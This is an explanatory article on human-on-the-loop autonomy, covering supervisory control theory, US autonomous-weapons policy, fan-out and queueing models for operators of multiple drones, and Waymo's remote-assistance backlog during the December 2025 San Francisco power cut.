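# Human-on-the-loop autonomy: how a human supervisor changes performance and security

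## What "on the loop" means, and how it differs from full autonomy and direct control

In human-on-the-loop autonomy, a machine decides and acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can redirect or stop it. Navies use it for guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Power companies use it in plants where software adjusts the process in normal operation and an operator watches for trouble. Researchers have also built teams of drones that divide a search among themselves under one supervisor. The name comes from control engineering, where an automatic controller works in a loop, sensing, acting, and sensing the result of its action. A person in the loop takes part in every cycle, while a person on the loop watches and intervenes when necessary.

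Designers choose this arrangement because software calculates faster than people and does not tire of repetitive work, but considers only the variables its programmers thought to include. For example, a program that divides a search area among five drones optimises a formula written in advance. If a bridge collapsed this morning, the formula probably has no term for it, but a person looking at the river may see it at once. People are also slow, easily distracted and open to deception, so whether a supervised system does better than the machine alone depends on details that the term "on the loop" does not specify.

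### One mission, four designs

Suppose a rescue service sends a drone to search a flooded valley for stranded people. Its heat camera picks up a warm patch on a roof some way off the planned route.

Under direct control, a pilot on the ground steers the drone continuously, using its camera feed. She must spot the patch and turn the aircraft herself, and the search stops if she lets go of the controls.

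In a human-in-the-loop design, the drone flies its route on its own but needs the operator's permission to leave it. The software plans a detour and displays it, and the drone hovers until the operator presses a button to approve it. If the operator is busy, the drone keeps hovering and drains its battery.

A human-on-the-loop drone turns towards the roof at once and shows the new route on the operator's map. She can send it somewhere else or call it home, but if she does nothing, the detour goes ahead.

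With full autonomy, the drone makes the same turn and nobody can prevent it. The valley walls may block the radio, or the link may work but the display may show so little that the operator learns of the detour only when the drone lands.

| Design | Who starts the detour | If the person does nothing | Time and information to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The pilot | The search stops | Continuous, while the video link holds |
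| Human-in-the-loop | The software proposes it, the operator releases it | The drone waits | Waiting provides the time; the display has to provide the information |
| Human-on-the-loop | The software | The detour goes ahead | Enough to stop or redirect the drone while that still matters |
| Full autonomy | The software | The detour goes ahead | None, or too little to be of use |

An on-the-loop system acts unless its supervisor intervenes, whereas an in-the-loop system waits for a person's approval. An on-the-loop system differs from a fully autonomous one in that the supervisor has enough time and information to intervene. This is much harder to determine from a specification than what the system does by default, because it depends on the person as well as the machine.

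Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, makes the same distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop robots. An in-the-loop robot works for a while, then halts for a command, while an on-the-loop robot can finish the task unaided, with a supervisor who can veto or stop it. He adds that an on-the-loop system can also be fully autonomous if its supervisor allows it to run by itself. However, a supervisor who watches the detour, understands it and leaves it alone is still supervising, so the drone is fully autonomous only while she is away.

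So the design depends on the whole arrangement at a given moment, and one aircraft can fly in all four ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives a commercial example. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop" because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call on whether to strike, which is an in-the-loop rule. The engineering would have permitted either design, and operating procedure determined which one applied.

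### Supervisory control and its two loops

The theory behind these designs goes back to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT who studied how people operate machines remotely. He used the term "supervisory control" for the general arrangement in which a person sets goals, receives information and gives new instructions from time to time, while a computer closes the control loop around the physical process.

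The drone has two control loops, one inside the other. The inner loop runs on board. Sensors measure position and attitude, the flight computer compares them with the plan, the motors change speed, the aircraft moves, and the sensors measure again, many times a second. The outer loop runs through the operator. She reads the map and the camera picture, decides that the northern bank matters more than the southern, and moves a waypoint, which gives the inner loop a new target. She may not intervene again for minutes.

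Let *r* be the position the drone should have and *y* the position its sensors report. The flight computer works to bring the error *r* − *y* to zero. The operator changes *r* rather than controlling the motors directly.

This split solved a practical problem with remote control. When signals take a second or two to travel, a pilot who steers directly is responding to errors that have already changed. She overshoots, corrects the overshoot, and can make the machine unstable. Putting the fast loop on board lets the machine make urgent corrections without that delay. The operator's instructions still arrive late, and she still has to wait to see whether they worked.

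Supervisory control is broader than human-on-the-loop autonomy. It includes machines that carry out an instruction, report and wait for the next one, and machines that keep running indefinitely while a person checks on them and makes changes when she sees a need. The supervisor is on the loop only in the second case.

Aviation researchers draw the same contrast between management by consent, in which the automation may act only after the pilot agrees, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Charles Billings discussed management by consent in his 1991 work on cockpit automation. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that it mattered to him because consent requires the pilot's involvement, and so at least some awareness of what the aircraft is doing.

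The two rules fail differently when attention lapses. Under consent, a distracted operator delays the mission or presses "approve" without reading, so the approval no longer works as a check. Under exception, a distracted operator lets the machine take an action that no person chose. Exception requires less attention while the machine is right, and it is the only practical rule when events move too fast for a person to approve each action. It also leaves the supervisor with nothing to do for long stretches, which causes the out-of-the-loop problem, a loss of awareness and skill that slows a takeover.

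A single machine can use both rules. The search drone might change its route unless the supervisor objects, but drop a life raft only with her consent. It therefore makes more sense to classify each function by whether a person supervises or approves it than to give the whole aircraft one label.

### Overlapping roles

On-the-loop systems rarely divide tasks cleanly between people and machines, because the automated planner and the human operator can often do the same things. This differs from giving each task to whichever does it better, an approach reflected in a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up for air traffic control in 1951. The list credited computers with speed, repetition and accurate calculation, and people with improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment.

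Roles overlap when two parties hold authority over the same decision or can each judge the same fact. In the rescue mission, the planner assigns drones to buildings and picks their routes, but the operator can reassign a drone or drag a waypoint across the map. The navigation software reports where the drone is, and the operator can judge its position herself by comparing the camera picture with the map.

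An operator and a planner that can both direct the same drone may give it conflicting instructions. Suppose the operator sends drone 2 to a school because she has heard by telephone that children are there. Thirty seconds later, the planner recalculates and redirects the drone to a closer farmhouse. The designers have to decide in advance whether a manual assignment binds the planner, for how long, and whether the operator sees a warning when the planner would undo it. Otherwise, she may have to repeat her instruction each time the planner recalculates. Always favouring the operator is also risky, since her instruction may rest on old information.

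If the navigation software and the operator both estimate position, but do so independently, a disagreement between them is evidence that something is wrong. A research group at Duke University built its work on this possibility. The group describes a supervisor's usual roles as setting goals, making high-level and moral decisions, and intervening in situations unfamiliar to the autonomous system. It then asks whether designers can use human presence to improve a system's guarantees, instead of treating the person as a complication.

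To study this, they extended an existing simulator for one operator and several drones. In normal mode, each drone's video matches its place on the map. In attack mode, a simulated adversary feeds the drone false satellite-navigation coordinates, so the map shows the false position while the video shows the drone's true surroundings. The researchers can vary how many recognisable features the landscape has, because the operator needs them to compare the video with the map.

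### Operator-supervised weapons in US policy

Governments have had to write these distinctions down for weapons. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which are "designed to allow operators to override operation of the weapon system" but can continue without further input (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the 2023 version but defined an operator as a person.

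Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon with a human on the loop is a kind of autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons with "on the loop". The match is inexact because a guided missile that homes by itself on a target its operator chose counts as semi-autonomous, even though the operator may be unable to call it back after launch.

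Nahavandi contrasts two weapons systems. He describes the Patriot air-defence system as in the loop because it selects a target under human-defined rules, then waits for confirmation before firing. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun used against missiles, searches, evaluates, tracks and fires once a crew has activated it, but a supervisor can abort with a button.

American policy does not require the Patriot's arrangement. Before the policy was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that it never uses the phrase "human in the loop". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who had run the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, was still correcting the mistaken belief that it requires a human in the loop two years after the revision.

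The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some of its provisions directly affect whether a supervisor can do her job. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or obtain further operator input. An on-the-loop weapon that needs this input to continue can become an in-the-loop one when it reaches those limits.

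The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons, chiefly those that defend an installation or a crewed platform by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks, and only for use against materiel targets such as missiles. The 2012 version called such weapons "human-supervised" and permitted them to defend crewed installations and platforms, but not to target humans. The 2023 exemption also covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles.

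It is slightly odd that the exemption relies on human supervision, because a saturation attack is close to the worst setting for a human veto. Many missiles arrive at once, and the supervisor has little time to intervene. The exemption makes more sense if much of the human judgment comes earlier, when a crew decides to activate the weapon in a place where almost anything approaching fast is hostile.

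The rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive, to be reviewed annually after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth that he was concerned about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to be public. The 2023 wording therefore remains the best guide, though an unpublished or very recent change is possible.

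NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The document contrasts current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change in who initiates actions is the step from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that describes present practice and does not rule out the future systems described in the doctrine.

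### A two-second veto, a hundred machines, a reader of logs

Engineers' scales of automation have long included a step at which the computer gives a person limited time to object and then acts. Suppose the limit is two seconds. An intervention succeeds only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < 2 seconds.

Two seconds may be enough for a gun crew member to stop an attack if she already knows that a friendly helicopter is due from the east, is watching that sector and has a hand on the abort button. She has done most of the understanding and deciding beforehand. A drone operator who has to compare a video picture with a map needs more than two seconds just to find the right street. If that is all the time she has, she can't use her veto, and the system is fully autonomous in practice. No fixed number of seconds separates on-the-loop control from full autonomy, because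 the time a supervisor needs depends on the decision.

The same inequality applies to a supervisor of a hundred drones, but its first term is long. If she checks each drone in turn for ten seconds, one round takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If a drone develops a fault that she must catch within five minutes, and a look is enough to reveal it, she has a 30 percent chance (300 seconds out of 1,000) of reaching it in time. She is therefore on the loop for slow faults but will miss most fast ones. An alarm that sends her straight to the right drone improves her chances, but only for faults the alarm can recognise. The number of machines one person can supervise, known as fan-out, therefore depends on the kind of fault expected.

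If a person only reads the logs afterwards, the mission was fully autonomous, because she could not step in while it was under way. Her audit may lead to a new rule or a retrained model, and over months such changes can matter more than any single veto, but it cannot protect anyone during the mission she is reviewing. The classification also depends on what counts as one operation. If a drone flies fifty short sorties and the operator reads each log before approving the next take-off, the design is in-the-loop for launches and fully autonomous in the air.

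### The objection to the loop metaphor

Wilson and colleagues want people to stop describing most AI systems this way. They object that "human in the loop" reassures readers without specifying what the human does, and they call the practice humanwashing, after greenwashing.

Their argument depends on two meanings of "loop". In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. In a control loop, sensors provide readings, commands go to the actuators, and the sensors then register the effect. Sheridan's diagram shows a control loop extended to pass through a person, and Wilson and colleagues accept it as a real human-in-the-loop system.

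They argue that a decision system has no such return path. When a program scores loan applications, for example, the information comes from many places and the decision goes to the applicant, but nobody expects the outcome to flow back to each source. A reviewer who glances at the score is not part of any loop. A vendor that borrows the engineers' phrase suggests that the reviewer's presence corrects errors as a controller would, when she may have neither the evidence to spot a bad score nor the authority to change it. They do find a genuine loop when people's feedback trains a model, but they say its purpose is learning and deny that it provides oversight.

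The contrast is probably too sharp for some cases. A bank does eventually learn which borrowers default. A software agent that runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command is in a loop with its surroundings much as a drone is, though it acts through keystrokes. The loop metaphor fits such agents better than it fits a scoring program.

Despite the objection, drones, vehicles and weapons do have a literal control loop, and the warning about information applies to them as much as to loan scoring. The drone's inner loop brings *r* − *y* to zero. An attacker who spoofs GPS by feeding the receiver counterfeit satellite signals adds an error *a* to the reported position, so that *y* = *x* + *a*, where *x* is the drone's true position. The flight computer still makes *y* equal to *r*, so the drone sits at *x* = *r* − *a*, off course by the amount the attacker chose, while the operator's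 map shows it on course. She has full control authority, and every command she sends will take effect, but she lacks information from a source other than the spoofed receiver.

Wilson and colleagues recommend asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect. The answers describe a design better than the word "on" does. "On the loop" is still a usable short name for a design in which the machine proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, provided that somebody has also checked whether the supervisor has enough time and information to do so.

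### Measures, and two different outcomes

Researchers use a few standard measures for this checking, including situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system and its surroundings, what it means and what is likely to follow. An operator might see that drone 3 has drifted left, realise that a crosswind is pushing it, and foresee that it will reach a power line in four minutes. She can fail at any of these steps, and seeing the drift doesn't help if she mistakes it for a planned turn.

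Task load is the amount of work a situation imposes, such as supervising six drones and answering a radio. Workload is the effort a particular person needs to do that work. The same six drones may bore a veteran and overwhelm a trainee, so counting drones measures task load but not workload.

The terms for detection come from signal detection theory. A hit is a real problem that the operator reports, a miss is one she does not report, and a false alarm is a report when nothing is wrong. If 10 of 40 position checks involve a spoofed drone, and she reports 8 of those 10 and 3 of the 30 genuine positions, her hit rate is 80 percent, her miss rate is 20 percent and her false-alarm rate is 10 percent. The hit rate means little on its own, because an operator who reported an attack on every check would score 100 percent.

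These measures contribute to two outcomes that are easily confused. Mission performance is how well the system does its job, including how many people it finds, how much area it covers, how long it takes and how many aircraft return. Attack resilience is how well it detects an attack, limits the damage and still completes the mission. A supervisor can raise one and lower the other. An operator who stops to verify every position may never lose a drone to spoofing. But when there is no spoofing, she searches less of the valley than a colleague who trusts the map, so the colleague will look like the better supervisor in any trial without an attack.

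## How many machines one supervisor can serve

While an operator verifies one drone's position, any other drone that needs her has to wait. Engineers model this as a queue with a single server, the operator. Requests for help arrive at an average rate λ, she can handle them at an average rate μ, and λ/μ is the share of her time that the work takes up. The model suits supervision because people solve complex problems one at a time, even if they switch between them quickly (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*).

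### The fan-out formula

In its simplest form, fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably unattended, and interaction time (IT) is how long it takes to serve it. The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich combined them in 2003:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a search drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs a new area to search, and the operator takes one minute to assign one. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) After she serves the first drone, she has nine minutes before it needs her again, enough to serve nine others. Her fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

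*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) explains that this formula assumes requests come one after another and the operator responds to each immediately, so no queue forms. The formula also assumes that she is never idle while a machine needs her and always turns to the right machine.

The first assumption fails as soon as the timing varies. If the times still average nine minutes and one minute but vary at random (exponentially, the usual textbook choice), a standard queueing calculation for ten drones gives an average wait of about two minutes per request. The operator is still idle about 17 percent of the time because the requests bunch together, so sometimes three drones need her at once and sometimes none do. Being busy the other 83 percent of the time is probably too much work, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies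 in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse.

### Three reasons a machine waits

Cummings and Mitchell divide a machine's waiting time by cause:

- **Interaction:** a drone circles while the operator works out its new route.
- **Queueing:** a second drone circles because she is still busy with the first.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** a third drone has finished its area and is circling too, but she hasn't noticed. Both overload and boredom can cause this, and it can last from seconds to minutes.

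Their extended formula adds the last two to the denominator. Interaction time already includes the first.

FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

WTQ is the total time spent queueing, and WTSA is the total time lost because the operator has not noticed a problem. If each drone in the example queues for 20 seconds and goes unnoticed for another 100, fan-out falls from ten to 540/(60 + 20 + 100) + 1 = 4, even though the drones need help just as often and the operator works just as fast once she starts.

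The formula counts some of the operator's time twice. While the second drone waits, she is serving the first, and the formula counts that time as interaction with the first drone and again as if she had spent it on the second. So it works better as a penalty for the time machines spend below standard than as a measure of her working hours. Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit.

The formula is also somewhat circular, because waits depend on the number of machines, which it is supposed to find. The queueing calculation that gave a two-minute wait for ten drones gives only about 21 seconds for four. Waits measured with one team size therefore may not hold for another.

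### The four-drone experiment

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones that attacked air defences on a timetable. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. The participants had to reroute drones around new threats, keep to the timetable and answer questions from a simulated commander.

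The researchers compared four versions of a scheduling aid, with three participants using each:

- The manual version listed the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive version drew the same information as a timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- The "superactive" version used management by exception. The software armed and fired weapons when the simulation's rules allowed it, unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

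Each person worked through two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds, queueing waits 35.0 seconds, and waits caused by lost situation awareness 263.7 seconds. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones.

When the researchers put the waits from the busier sessions into their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the scheduling aid. The 36 percent fall was under management by exception, where the software took over arming and firing but the operator still had to notice when a drone was flying into a threat area or its plan no longer worked.

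These percentages compare two calculations. The simulation always had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people would fail with more. With only three people per aid, individual differences could also have affected the comparison, and the researchers caution against generalising.

There is some uncertainty in how the study measured awareness. It counted a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator silently deciding which drone to help could have counted as unaware. Still, loss of awareness was by far the largest source of delay, and the basic formula leaves it out.

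The active aid was meant to reduce the operator's workload, but participants who used it unexpectedly became absorbed in improving the schedule, partly because a recommended change could remove one conflict and create another. Meanwhile, they lost track of the drones. In the busier sessions, they had significantly longer queues than people with the management-by-exception version, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

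### Measuring the whole team

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, varied the number of machines. They argue that a useful set of measures has to cover how well the person and a robot work together during an interaction, how well the robot performs while the person ignores it, and how well the person divides her attention, which the basic fan-out formula doesn't measure.

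Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots in a maze. The robots had eight minutes to carry as many objects as possible out of the maze before it "blew up". Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States. This task stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

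The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. Teams of four to six robots gave the best results.

Another task would have a different peak, so the reasons for the peak matter more than the number. Interaction time hardly changed, differing by just 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams, but neglect time changed drastically. People with two robots had time to interfere and often rerouted a robot that was doing acceptably. People with eight robots left each one alone for longer and sent it deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's habits and other duties as well as the quality of the robot. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, contrary to the formula's assumption that the operator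 always chooses correctly.

Crandall and Cummings then tested four ways of predicting fan-out from sessions with a single team size.

| Prediction based on | Result, compared with the observed peak of four to six |
|---|---|
| Average number of robots active at once | Rose with the size of the team measured; about four from the eight-robot sessions |
| Neglect and interaction times (the basic formula) | Rose almost in step with the size of the team measured; within range from the six- and eight-robot sessions |
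| Neglect, interaction and wait times (the extended formula) | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| Interaction time and the robot's performance with and without attention | Three from the two-, four- and eight-robot sessions; five from the six-robot sessions |

None of the methods was consistently right. A company that tests its system with two robots per operator and applies the basic formula will get an estimate that mostly reflects how people handle two robots. Including waits made the predictions steadier, which supports Cummings and Mitchell's case for measuring waits, but the predictions were still not accurate.

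The formulas also do not account for the quality of the operator's help. Nehme and Cummings note that neither version connects fan-out to how well the mission goes. An operator who gives quick but poor instructions has a high fan-out because the interaction time is short.

### When a machine can safely wait

Some machines can wait longer than others. If *D* is the time between the start of a problem and serious harm, a machine can safely wait only if

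WTSA + WTQ + IT < *D*.

A drone hovering over an empty field can wait for its supervisor until its battery runs low, while one drifting towards a power line may need help within four minutes. Stopping is not always safe. Cummings and Mitchell point out that an underwater vehicle that has surfaced to communicate may be in danger for as long as it stays on the surface.

Short deadlines can make fan-out irrelevant. If two drones each need the operator within ten seconds of a fault, and each fault takes her a minute to handle, she can't guarantee to help both in time, even if faults are rare and she is idle most of the day. A system with such deadlines needs a second operator or machines that can put themselves into a safe state.

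An operator can also take requests in the order they arrive or handle the most urgent first. Handling urgent requests first shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for the rest, but it works only when someone or something recognises the urgency. A spoofed drone reports normal operation, so it doesn't enter the queue. In a human-on-the-loop design it also keeps moving, so the harm may grow while the operator is busy with other machines.

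### When the number of machines changes

The fan-out formulas assume a team of fixed size, but drones break down, leave for other jobs or join halfway through. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the supervisor. Participants saw seven-second clips of coloured drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

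In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

After a small change in swarm size, reported workload depended partly on the previous size. Compared with people whose swarm had stayed the same size throughout, those who reached that size from a smaller swarm generally reported the same or lower workload, while those who came from a larger one reported the same or higher workload, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. Accuracy showed no clear pattern.

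With a change of eight drones, the differences in workload largely disappeared. Accuracy now fell after increases and improved after decreases.

Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset. The results fit that version of their hypothesis but not the other, which predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline. The differences shrank instead. The researchers report averages and standard errors rather than significance tests, and the groups were small.

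The task was also narrow. In a real system, software could usually report a missing drone, and the researchers say that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The study still gives some reason to add drones a few at a time, and not to assume that an overloaded operator will recover as soon as a few are removed.

### Forty-three robotaxis per agent

Robotaxi companies use the same kind of queue on public roads. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

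These agents respond to requests from the cars, and a car can reject their advice. When a car stops and waits for an agent to confirm a decision, the design is human-in-the-loop for that decision. For the rest of the trip it is closer to full autonomy, because nobody is monitoring the car. These requests remove most of the delay from unnoticed problems, but they can't help with a problem that the car's software does not detect.

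A ratio of 43 cars per agent implies that neglect time is at least 42 times interaction time. If an answer takes 30 seconds, each car has to go at least 21 minutes between questions, and at 21 minutes the agents would have no idle time. The load is probably lower because some cars are off the road at any moment, but some agents also have other duties, such as responding to collisions.

Outsiders can't properly calculate how many machines one supervisor can serve. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, an error that a short queue for the agent's attention would not have prevented.

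### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and had not yet adapted them to its current fleet size.

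According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of the cars' requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at junctions with failed signals, waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the share caused by the backlog is unknown. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reported the number of stops as the number of cars, giving a figure of more than 1,500 robotaxis.

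*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. So the outage had also overloaded the hotline, a second queue that the city needed to deal with the problems caused by the first.

The backlog does not explain every problem, though. One Waymo was blocking fire crews at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before requests surged.

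### Why an average ratio fails

Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are busy. If the cars' requests are independent, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about five, so a staff of 70 is more than enough.

If a power cut makes 700 cars request help at the same moment, the 70 agents, even if all are free, can answer only 70 cars at once and another 70 every half minute. The last cars wait four and a half minutes, and half of the 700 wait more than two minutes. Yet these requests take up only about 8 percent of the agents' time in that hour and raise their total load to 44 percent, so a manager looking at the hourly average would conclude that the company had more than enough staff.

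The company would need 350 agents just for the burst if every answer had to start within 30 seconds. It could need more, because this figure assumes each car requests help only once, but a real car might drive on to the next dark junction and request help again.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of remote assistance for driverless vehicles. The size of a batch of requests affects performance more than the average arrival rate does, and a rapid burst of requests can have much the same effect as a batch.

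On real streets, the requests also affect one another. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might therefore respond correctly to one car's request, but that car still can't move until somebody frees the car in front.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right about the decision to keep operating. But the cars' software generated the requests, and hiring enough people to handle such a burst would leave most of them idle on ordinary days.

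Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and makes them less likely to send requests about dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in such requests triggers an internal alert. Waymo has also introduced a form of triage for operational problems, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026).

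Moving all the agents closer to the cars would do little to reduce a backlog. Waymo gives a typical one-way signal delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas agents and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States, and the 100-millisecond difference is negligible when a car has been waiting for minutes.

At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company analyses demand for assistance in detail and can add agents to match it, KQED reported. That works for demand the company can foresee. An earthquake or a flood could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once in situations that a blackout marker doesn't cover, and the extra agents would have to be at their desks within minutes.

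## Watching, noticing and taking over

Having enough supervisors doesn't guarantee that one of them will act in time. A supervisor who is free to help still has to look at the right display, notice that something has changed, understand why and choose a response. The machine then has to obey. All of this has to fit within *D*, the time before serious harm:

*t*(look) + *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(choose) + *t*(obey) < *D*.

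### Sixty seconds to a power line

Suppose one supervisor watches six search drones, each on its own screen, and looks at each screen for eight seconds in turn. A crosswind starts to push drone 3 towards a power line, which it will hit in 60 seconds. Once she is looking at the right screen, she needs five seconds to notice the drift, 15 to work out that the wind is causing it and five to choose a new course. The drone needs another five to receive the command and turn away. (These numbers are invented.)

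| Stage | Drift begins as she turns to drone 3 | Drift begins as she turns away from drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the right screen | 0 s | 40 s |
| Notice the drift | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understand the cause | 15 s | 15 s |
| Choose a response | 5 s | 5 s |
| The drone obeys | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 30 s | 70 s |
| Outcome | 30 seconds to spare | 10 seconds too late |

If the drift begins at a random moment while she is looking at the other five drones, it could be up to 40 seconds before she looks back at drone 3. She is in time if the wait is no longer than 30 seconds, which is 75 percent of cases. Practising until she can choose a response in one second would raise this to 85 percent. A tone that drew her eyes to drone 3 at once would raise it to 100 percent, as long as she still trusted the tone.

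She can also act before she understands the problem. If she tells the drone to hover as soon as she notices the drift, and deciding takes two seconds, even the worst case takes only 52 seconds. She can look for the cause afterwards if the drone can hold its position against the wind.

Average times can be misleading. If the five stages take 50 seconds on average, the sum satisfies the inequality, but the supervisor will still be late whenever a diagnosis takes more than ten seconds longer than usual.

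Each stage can fail. The supervisor may not look at the screen because another drone is keeping her busy, or she may look and see nothing wrong because a slow drift resembles normal flight. She may also misjudge the cause. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes an experiment in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they did not use all the available cues. Even a supervisor who understands the problem may wait for the machine to solve it. Finally, the machine may not do what she wants, because the radio link has failed or she has used the wrong control. In one of the Volvo experiments described below, a driver who had fallen asleep pressed the accelerator by mistake when asked to brake.

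### Rare events and boredom

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

On-the-loop supervision often resembles Mackworth's task. Chen and colleagues warn that when a machine makes all the decisions, the supervisor's job becomes a vigilance task, which can lead to complacency and mistakes. A more reliable machine makes the task harder, because its supervisor sees fewer faults and has less reason to expect one.

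Cummings's four-drone experiment showed how busy operators lose track of their aircraft. She later studied operators with too little to do. In a study published in 2013, she and her colleagues had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system required input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the participants were distracted for almost half the time.

Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. One of them checked the task periodically and came within 1 percent of the top score. This strategy works if the supervisor checks often enough to catch problems before they become dangerous. A person who looks up every three minutes can catch a drone that is slowly running out of battery, but will usually miss one that is 60 seconds from hitting a power line.

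### Reliable machines and complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. Onnasch and Wickens (2013) note in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* that operators sometimes rely too much on highly reliable automation because it has run properly for a long time before its first failure.

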